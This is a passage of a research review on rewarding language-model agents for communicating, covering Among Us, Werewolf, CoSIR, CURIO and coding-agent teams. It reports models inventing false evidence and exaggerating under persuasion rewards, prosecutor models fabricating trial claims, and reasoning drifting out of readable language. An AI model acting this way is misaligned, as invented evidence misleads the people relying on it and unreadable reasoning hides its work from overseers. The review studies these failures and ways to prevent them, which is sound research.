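Some researchers use the word "intrinsic" more loosely. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained models to play Twenty Questions. They rewarded a question if the reply raised the model's own probability for the secret word. They called this reward intrinsic, although calculating it requires knowing the secret word. With this reward added, a model with 4 billion parameters found the word in 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% when only the final result was rewarded.

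A version of the speaking reward that didn't use the answer would be more clearly intrinsic, but it would also reward misleading messages. If the program rewarded any message that made crewmates more certain, convincing them that Yellow was guilty would be rewarded as much as exposing Green. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* to measuring deception by how much a listener's beliefs change, since the change could be towards the truth or away from it.

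The speaking reward uses the answer, so it comes closer than most rewards to a motive researchers attribute to children, the wish to give someone information they need. Unlike Hazra's decoding reward, it depends on what the actual listeners come to believe.

### How much the crewmates improved

Sarkar and colleagues trained three sets of crewmates from different random seeds. In the main comparison, they kept the impostor and one crewmate fixed, using a model trained only to identify impostors. Without training, RWKV won less than 20% of games, as did a version with 7 billion parameters. Training on the game's rewards raised the win rate considerably, and adding the listening loss raised it sharply again. Adding the speaking reward as well raised it slightly further, to twice the rate of crewmates trained on the game's rewards alone. The methods ranked in much the same order on other maps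 and with other numbers of players.

The full method's small gain over the version without the speaking reward fits the researchers' observation that crewmates often shared their suspicions even without that reward. But the two versions also differed in the weight of the listening loss, which the researchers set to 3.0 in the full method and 0.1 in the other to keep training stable. Some of the gain could therefore come from stronger listening training, and it is hard to say whether the speaking reward helped at all.

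It is also unclear how much the listening loss improves listening, because it trains a crewmate to draw conclusions from everything it has experienced, including any murder it saw. In a separate test using games in which untrained models wrote the messages, the loss raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at identifying impostors from 20% to 62%. Those messages were mostly unfocused, so the model probably learned much more from what it saw than from what it heard. Playing the trained crewmates' games with scrambled messages would show how much the discussions contributed, but the researchers report no such test.

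They then trained impostors and crewmates in turn against each other to test whether the strategy was easy to beat. The crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the seed. The impostors learned to accuse innocent players in the same style as the crewmates. This sometimes worked, because crewmates that hadn't seen the murder tended to support whatever others claimed.

Zhang and colleagues later tested similar signals in several larger models and also found it easier to train models to identify hidden roles than to persuade others. In one persuasion task, a player tried to direct the group's votes towards a chosen target. Training increased its success by 28.7% with one model but by only 2.1% with another. They then trained whole teams on both skills. In nine-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. However, training also rewarded events such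 as voting out a werewolf, which is most of what the team must do to win, so the two skills may not explain all of the improvement.

Tests with prompts show that persuasion depends on knowing whom to accuse. Without any training, a 4-billion-parameter model won 21% of Werewolf games. Telling it to plan how to influence others lowered its win rate to 12%, but telling it to work out the hidden roles as well raised the rate to 34%.

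### Accusations and invented evidence

The untrained RWKV often imagined a wider story around the game or acted out a character. After training with the full method, crewmates usually named a suspect, which made others more likely to vote against that player. They also offered evidence in the style of the game's reports. For example, a crewmate might say that Green was leaving the room with the body, which suggests Green was running away.

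Some of this evidence was false. In one discussion that Sarkar and colleagues reproduce, Yellow had found Purple dead in room (2,0). Green then announced that Red had killed Blue in room (1,0), although Blue was still alive and spoke next. Red was the impostor, and the group voted Red out. Green named the wrong victim and room, but the speaking reward depends only on whether the others come to suspect the right player.

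The formula also favours exaggeration. Suppose a listener suspects three players equally, and an accusation raises its belief in the accused player's guilt by δ and lowers its belief in each of the other two by δ/2. If the accusation is right with probability *p*, the expected reward from this listener is

$$p\,\delta-(1-p)\,\frac{\delta}{2}=\frac{\delta\,(3p-1)}{2}.$$

Whenever *p* is above one third, the reward grows with δ. A speaker that is only 40% sure should therefore try to make the listener completely certain, and a made-up eyewitness report is a good way to do that. If the reward were instead the change in log probability, with losses counted in full, its expected value would be highest when the listener ended up exactly as confident as the speaker, because the speaker's loss would be unlimited if the listener were certain of the wrong answer.

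Sarkar and colleagues weren't sure whether the false statements came from the training method or from a small model's poor memory. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied this question with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The model acts as prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and has a fixed list of evidence, so any claim the list doesn't support counts as invented. Its reward is the rise in a juror model's belief that the defendant should be convicted. With an initially sceptical juror, 100 training steps raised invented claims from about one per trial to more than six.

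The researchers then asked the prosecutor models whether claims they had invented were true. The models sometimes recognised the inventions and sometimes accepted them as real evidence. Mistakes were more common later in training and when the question came in the middle of the argument. The inventions therefore seem to come partly from deception and partly from confusion. Training the models to recognise invented claims made them almost perfect at it, but they misbehaved about as often as before. Penalising misconduct directly reduced it more, but made the models somewhat less persuasive.

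This reward is cruder than the one in Among Us, since a prosecutor earns it whether or not the defendant is guilty. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also uses a reward that doesn't depend on the truth in deduction games. A player is rewarded for making the next speaker more likely to give replies that suit the player's side. This raised the overall win rate of one kind of Werewolf agent from 38.6% to 44.7%, and it works for both werewolves and villagers.

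Abdulhai and colleagues show how a belief-based reward could discourage models from making things up. They measure how far a listener's beliefs about several facts, such as five features of a house for sale, end up from the truth. Models trained to keep this distance small were 77.6% less deceptive than other instruction-tuned models. In Among Us, such a reward could penalise Green for making others believe that Blue was dead, even if they voted for the right player.

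### Drifting out of English and falling silent

Training can also damage the models' language. Sarkar and colleagues added a penalty based on the KL divergence to keep each trained model close to the original RWKV. For each token, the penalty is 0.05 times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the original's. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 50% and the original gives it 1%, the penalty is about 0.20. The penalties for a message of 20 such tokens would total 3.9 points, compared with a reward of 1 point for winning. When the penalty's weight was too low, every model trained by reinforcement learning began producing random tokens within a few rounds of training and stopped improving at the game.

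Researchers had seen this kind of drift before. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) describes an image-captioning model that learned from a task reward and began to repeat "camping". With a KL penalty, it wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is fluent, although the paper marks "on" as a mistake. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) instead repeatedly copied a model, trained the copy on the task and had the original imitate it. This reduced drift and improved performance on the task.

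When all the crewmates in Among Us learned together, they sometimes stopped talking and sent only blank lines. The impostor didn't know this convention, so it was the only one to speak, and everyone voted against it. In another version, the crewmates all waited in the starting room and voted out whoever moved. Both conventions won nearly every game at first, but they would fail against an impostor that knew them.

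The speaking reward would not have prevented the silence. Suppose each crewmate suspects three players equally and the convention is already in place. When Yellow stays silent, Pink and Blue rule Yellow out, and each one's belief in the true impostor rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Yellow therefore earns 1/3 of a point for saying nothing.

To solve this, the researchers held one crewmate fixed while the others learned. That crewmate kept talking and didn't adopt the others' habits, so speaking no longer identified the impostor.

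The models also began to insert the codes for game actions into their discussions. An additional loss that trained them to predict the game's next report stopped this, but also made their messages resemble those reports. This loss, rather than the speaking reward, may therefore explain the form of some of the apparent evidence in the discussions.

### What changes when agents already share a language

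In the box game, a speaker can't benefit from a better code until the listener begins to understand it. Two copies of a language model, however, have both already learned from human text what "The impostor is Player Green" means, so a speaker can get a useful reaction on its first attempt. Because the messages already have meanings, the reward only has to make some of them, such as accusations, more common than others, such as rambling.

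This helps explain why crewmates discussed their suspicions without a speaking reward, while pairs in the digit game never learned to communicate from the task reward alone. A shared language also makes it easier to work with unfamiliar partners. The trained crewmates could cooperate with a crewmate that hadn't adapted to them, whereas agents that invent their own codes usually fail with new partners.

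Agents that start with English don't necessarily keep its meanings. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found that rewarding agents for likely-sounding sentences partly preserved grammar but did not keep meanings intact. The invented evidence in Among Us may be an early stage of the same process. If crewmates report that Green was leaving the room whenever they suspect Green, the sentence is still good English, but its practical meaning has become "vote for Green". A KL penalty measures only how unlikely the words are, so it can't detect this change.

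The problem also occurs in recent, more capable models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly use words in non-standard ways in their reasoning, sometimes so much that people can't follow it. The training it describes rewards only the final answer and does nothing to keep the reasoning in ordinary language.

Language models can also invent new languages. In *GlossoGen* (2026), models handled a simulated emergency with a limit on messages. With that limit and a postmortem stage, sufficiently capable models developed non-English languages with productive rules of grammar. Newcomers, including some models too weak to invent a language, could learn these languages. Unlike the untrained agents in the box game, these models already had a common language, which may have made it much easier to settle on another.

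## Language models rewarded for sharing, asking and using information

A crewmate in Among Us could earn a reward for a made-up report if it led others to suspect the right player. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by training language models on a task simple enough for a program to check every statement and calculate its value to each listener. The method, CoSIR, gives separate rewards for sharing information, asking for it and using it. The trained models also did better on seven collaboration tasks that were not in their training.

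### A rating table split among teammates

In each game, a team of two to four agents must choose the best of four options. The program rates every option as −1 (poor), 0 (average) or +1 (good) on five attributes, such as safety, and the option with the highest total is correct. Each agent sees only some of these 20 ratings. The agents take turns writing messages in ordinary language, then choose privately.

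In 45% of the games, the ratings that everyone can see favour a wrong option. The right one is clearly ahead only if the team combines all the ratings that individual agents hold. Each teammate also has a 30% chance of missing a message, unless it contains a request for that teammate, and the agents never find out who missed what.

For each agent, the program calculates how likely each option is to be the best, given the ratings the agent has seen or heard. It considers every complete table that fits those ratings and has a single winner, and treats these tables as equally likely. Suppose an agent lacks only option A's safety rating, and A and B are otherwise tied ahead of the other two options. A good rating would make A the winner, and a poor one would make B the winner. The game doesn't allow ties, which rules out an average rating, so A and B each have a probability of 1/2 of being the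 best.

Team surprisal measures how improbable the right answer looks to the whole team. It is the sum

$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i),$$

where $y^*$ is the right option and $K_i$ is everything agent *i* has seen or heard. A message is worth the amount by which it lowers this sum.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, only agent 1 knows that option A, the right answer, has a good safety rating. When agent 1 reports this, two teammates each raise their probability for A from 1/4 to 1/2. Their surprisal at the right answer falls from 2 bits to 1, so the report is worth 1 bit for each teammate, or 2 bits in total. A teammate that already knew the rating would add nothing to this value. The program then multiplies the total by 0.7 to allow for lost messages, which leaves 1.4 bits.

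Sarkar and colleagues polled the actual crewmates about their beliefs, whereas these probabilities are those an ideal reasoner would assign. A speaker therefore earns a reward for a useful rating even if the listening model misreads it.

### Why a lucky guess earns nothing

A speaker can earn a positive reward for a statement only if it is true and based on the speaker's own briefing or a teammate's report. Every statement carries a penalty of 0.01. An invented rating carries a further penalty of 0.04, even if it is correct, but passing on a teammate's false report does not. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues reward werewolves for turning suspicion on innocent players.

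True statements can also make the right answer seem less likely for a while. Suppose the right answer is A, and a listener lacks two of its ratings. A's other three ratings add up to 0, and its nearest rival has a total of −1. Of the nine possible pairs of missing ratings, six put A ahead, one puts the rival ahead and two produce a tie. Excluding ties, the probability that A is the right answer is 6/7. The missing ratings are poor for safety and good for price. Hearing about safety first lowers A's probability to 1/2 and raises the listener's surprisal by 0.78 bits. Hearing about price then makes A certain and lowers surprisal by 1 bit.

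To avoid punishing honesty, Chen and colleagues count the first report as worth zero instead of −0.78, so the rewards no longer add up to the total change. Before the allowance for lost messages, an agent that gives both ratings at once earns 0.22 bits, while one that gives the bad news first and the good news a turn later earns a full bit. Training shouldn't teach agents to exploit this difference, because it credits each statement only with the reward it earns that turn.

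### Rewards for asking and for using the answer

A question brings no information until someone answers it. CoSIR values it by what a truthful answer would be worth to everyone except the agent that gives it. If agent 2 asks for A's safety rating before agent 1 has shared it, the question is worth 2 bits, the same as the report. The full reward is

$$r_{\text{ask}} = p_{\text{next}} \cdot \min\{2,\ \delta\, V\},$$

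where *V* is the value of the truthful answer, or zero if the answer would raise surprisal. The factor δ is 0.3 if the asker has already heard a rating for that entry and 1 otherwise, and $p_{\text{next}}$ is the probability that the agent with the answer will get another turn. If that probability is one half, the 2-bit question earns 1. Asking for something the agent already has, or that no teammate knows, costs 0.10. Ignoring a question that one could answer costs the same.

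The agent receives this reward immediately, whether or not anyone replies. The calculation uses the actual hidden rating, so two equally sensible questions can earn different amounts. In the example with A's two missing ratings, asking about price would earn a reward and asking about safety would earn none, although the asker couldn't have known this beforehand. These chance differences should largely average out over many games.

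Models rarely asked useful questions early in training, so Chen and colleagues added a few written examples whenever asking a question was the best move.

The third reward depends on the agent's private answers. When it answers, the agent names its preferred option and adds up the ratings it knows for each of the four options. Its reward is the probability that its choice is right, given what it has seen and heard, plus the fraction of totals it got right. An agent that picks an option with a probability of 0.6 and gets three totals right earns 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35. It can earn this even if the option is wrong, because the reward is for following the evidence. Sarkar's listening loss instead pushed a crewmate towards the true impostor, whatever the evidence suggested.

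*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) finds that language models can have difficulty using even complete messages, so a reward for using information seems necessary.

### Transfer to seven other tasks

Chen and colleagues trained three small models, each playing every agent in its team. At each turn, the model wrote 16 candidate messages. The program scored all of them and picked one at random to continue the discussion. Training ran for three rounds of 60 games and took about 15 hours.

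The researchers then tested the models on seven tasks, each scored out of 100. In HiddenBench, for example, four agents must make a decision using facts that only some of them know. In SplitQA, they must connect facts from separate documents. A comparison group played the same rating game but learned only from the team's final result.

| Model | Total before training, out of 700 | Gain with final result only | Gain with CoSIR |
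|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.6 | 11.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 333.2 | 1.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 208.0 | 3.1 | 27.9 |

CoSIR raised the average score on every task for every model. The 31.9-point gain averages about 4.6 points per task, but a third of it came from HiddenBench, where Qwen3-8B rose from 64.2 to 75.0. HiddenBench is also among the tasks most similar to the rating game. Some other gains are too small to mean much on their own. For example, Qwen3-4B gained only 0.4 points on SplitQA, where scores varied by about 4 or 5 points between runs. Scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and following instructions changed by less than one point.

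CoSIR had two advantages over outcome-only training. It rewarded information, and it scored every candidate message, while the comparison group got only one result per game, for the discussion that actually took place. With only 180 games, the comparison group had very little to learn from. The experiment shows that detailed feedback helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from measuring information or which of the three rewards matters most.

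In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026), speakers describe what they can see to a listener that has to answer a question. Whether a more detailed reward for the speakers helped depended on how the listener chose its answer. The detailed reward was the probability the listener gave to the right answer, and the simpler one recorded only whether its top choice was right. When the listener reasoned step by step, it was right 34.7% of the time with the detailed reward and 32.9% with the simpler one. When it only scored the options, the detailed reward did worse, at 30.7% against 32.9%.

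### What changed in the discussions

All three models shared more of their private information after training. In HiddenBench, the proportion of private facts disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 9.9% to 15.3% for Gemma. Qwen3-8B also disclosed more in its first message, which gave teammates more time to use the information.

In one HiddenBench problem, four agents must choose a warehouse after a storm. Everyone knows that Central Depot is near a highway, but one agent knows that its generator no longer works, and another knows that Hilltop Storage is the only site with a full staff. Before training, neither agent mentioned its fact, and the team chose a third warehouse that had lost half its roof. After training, both shared their facts in the first round, and the team chose Hilltop. Chen and colleagues selected this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often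 such changes happened.

They also had another language model look for common failures in conversations from three of the tasks:

| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ignoring a teammate's input | 26.3% | 22.8% |
| going ahead without asking | 36.4% | 32.0% |
| not checking the answer properly | 51.3% | 45.9% |
| withholding information | 18.5% | 18.7% |
| repeating steps | 85.1% | 85.6% |
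| not knowing when to stop | 18.5% | 22.4% |

The results for withholding and disclosure seem to conflict, perhaps because disclosure is a count of particular facts revealed while withholding is a judgement about a whole conversation. A team that reveals six facts out of eight instead of five may still count as withholding.

The training game may help explain why repetition didn't fall. Suppose an agent has already sent the 2-bit report from the earlier example. Each of its two teammates has a 30% chance of having missed it, so repeating it is worth 0.3 × 2 × 0.7 = 0.42 bits on average, while the penalty for an extra statement is only 0.01. Repeating an important fact is therefore a good strategy in the rating game, but it mostly wastes a turn in the test tasks, where messages don't get lost this way.

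### A curiosity reward for learning about a user

CURIO, the method in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), rewards a model for finding out about the person it is talking to, rather than about a table as in the rating game. It addresses a weakness of ordinary training from human feedback, which often scores a conversation only at the end. Natasha Jaques, a co-author, had earlier proposed the influence reward.

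CURIO adds a second model that reads the conversation after every reply and estimates what type of user is speaking. If $b_t(u)$ is the probability it gives to the true type *u* before turn *t*, one version of the reward is

$$r_t = \gamma \ln b_{t+1}(u) - \ln b_t(u),$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Another version leaves out the logarithms. Suppose a tutor is talking to a student who learns best through stories, and the second model initially gives this type a probability of 0.5. The tutor asks how the student likes to learn, and the reply raises the probability to 0.9. Ignoring the discount, the question earns ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59.

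This is an example of potential-based reward shaping, which adds the change in some measure of the current situation, called the potential, to the task reward. Here the potential is ln *b*(*u*). Adding this change provably doesn't affect which policies are best, as long as the potential has the same value, such as zero, whenever a conversation ends.

This is because the changes cancel. Suppose the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.9, falls to 0.6 and returns to 0.9. The rewards are 0.59, −0.41 and 0.41, so confusing the second model and then correcting it gains nothing. Setting the potential to zero at the end adds a final reward of −ln 0.9 = 0.11, for a total of 0.69. Every conversation that starts at 0.5 gets this same total, so adding these rewards can't rank a worse conversation above a better one. They only provide some of the feedback earlier. CoSIR's rule of counting negative changes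 as zero breaks this cancellation.

### What the curiosity reward achieved

Wan and colleagues tested CURIO in two settings, using language models as simulated users. In the first, the model had to recommend an exercise plan that suited the user's profile. It chose correctly 54% of the time before training, 68.5% after ordinary training over whole conversations, and up to 87.5% with CURIO. The improvement from CURIO also carried over better to unfamiliar users. They suspect that the ordinary model had memorised links between superficial details and particular plans, while the CURIO model had learned to ask questions that told users apart.

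In the second setting, the model taught students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. All the rewards based on the student's true type made the teaching more personalized. The shaping versions harmed conversation quality less, and an automated judge rated the logarithmic version above ordinary training.

Rewards based only on certainty worked less well. If the second model moves from 50/50 to 90/10, its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the tutor receives a reward of 0.53 bits even if the 90% is on the wrong type. The logarithmic reward would be 0.85 bits for the right type and −2.32 bits for the wrong one. Models trained to reduce entropy did well with one type of student and badly with the other. A tutor might keep pushing hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories, apparently because this made the second model more certain that the student was the hands-on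 type.

A fall in entropy can also be written as a change in potential, so the shaping theorem covers it. But the theorem is about the best possible policy, and training can still produce a worse one. If the potential isn't reset at the end, the tutor also keeps its reward for creating false certainty.

CURIO's reward comes closer to specific curiosity, as Ady and colleagues define it, than most rewards in emergent communication. It concerns a particular unknown and stops once the model has found the answer. However, the designers decide what the model should be curious about, and calculating the reward again requires the right answer during training.

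Other researchers have applied the same idea to practical questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a model proposes several clarifying questions, a simulated user answers each one, and the reward is the resulting information gain. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) lets the model either ask the user about the goal or check with a verifier what to do next. Both methods base the reward on the actual reply, so a question that gets a useless answer receives little reward. CoSIR would reward the same question as if the answer had been truthful and complete.

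### Coding agents that gained nothing from messages

Neither CoSIR nor CURIO rewards the number of messages. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) shows why rewarding it would be a mistake. The study used teams in which a lead agent gives work to several others. Most tests used 200 tasks in which the team had to reproduce a program that it could run but whose code it couldn't see. Workers normally reported to the lead only when they had finished, but in one experiment all running agents could also message each other at any time.

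The models were three versions of GPT-5.6, with Sol the most capable and Luna the cheapest. The last column compares each team with the same team without messaging, on a 100-point scale, and gives 95% intervals.

| Team | Messages per task | Workers' questions that the lead answered | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| all Sol | 16.9 | 74% | +0.4 ± 1.2 |
| all Terra | 13.3 | 28% | −1.4 ± 1.5 |
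| all Luna | 10.9 | 9% | −7.1 ± 2.3 |

More capable models sent more messages, but messaging didn't improve any team's score. The Luna teams' scores fell considerably, and half of their workers' attempts to send messages failed, usually because the message had the wrong format or named an agent that didn't exist. In the Sol teams, 84% of messages went from workers to the lead. Samway and colleagues conclude that most were status reports to a lead that would get each worker's results anyway. Telling workers to treat one another as collaborators raised the number of messages between them only from 0.7 to 1.0 per task.

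Samway and colleagues acknowledge that they gave agents no incentive to use the channel, so the experiment didn't test what trained communicators could do. Still, it shows that agents can send more messages without any benefit. A reward for each message would encourage more status reports, and an influence reward would encourage any message that made the lead change its plans.

The same study found that some information was very useful. When workers explored the program before the lead wrote any code, the score rose by 2.2 points as the number of workers grew from two to sixteen. The number of times they ran the program rose from 15 to 109, and their reports grew from 17,000 to 75,000 characters. These workers told the lead things it had not had time to find out. When workers checked the finished code instead, adding more than four brought no further improvement.

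Other results fit this explanation. *PACE* (2026) proves that messages can't add information when all the agents have the same material, although a discussion may still help by giving them more time to think. Dividing the material among the agents makes a gain possible but doesn't guarantee one. CoSIR's rating game and several of its test tasks divide information by design, so its results may not carry over to teams where everyone can see the same files.

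### Paying for messages that make a difference

Team surprisal would not fully solve the problem of status reports. It compares what a teammate knows before and after a message. A worker's early report may well tell the lead something new, so the reward would be positive even if the lead was about to receive the same information. The message's value to the team is the difference between the lead getting it and not getting it.

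*The Trace Is the State* (2026) directly measures the difference a message makes to the final result, using a method called C3. C3 returns to the point where an agent sent a message, samples alternative messages, runs each version to the end and compares the results. If the lead agent would have learned the same thing a minute later, an early report should receive almost no reward. The method is possible because the program can restore a written conversation exactly, whereas returning a robot and its surroundings to an earlier state would be difficult.

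The drawback is the computation needed for the extra runs, which grows with the length of the conversation and the number of messages. Of the methods selected in a May 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, only C3 valued individual messages this way. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses a coarser comparison, between the team's result with and without a whole agent. This often helped pairs of models solve mathematics problems, but the gains varied with the model and the type of problem.

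*Mosaic* (2026) scores a helper agent's report by how much it changes the main agent's probability of giving the true answer, so the method needs only the final answer to be known. This extends the idea behind team surprisal to tasks without a table of ratings. Chen and colleagues name the lack of such a table as the main obstacle to using their rewards on open-ended work, where nobody can list all the relevant facts.

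A reward for useful information can still produce long messages. In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, a version that credited each speaker with the effect of removing its message reached 35.2% accuracy but averaged 108 words per message, well over the researchers' 60-word limit. Crediting the speakers jointly gave 34.7% with 49 words. One remedy is to train the team on both accuracy and the number of tokens it uses, as in *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026). This suppresses redundant exchanges and lets a single agent work alone when its teammates have nothing to add.
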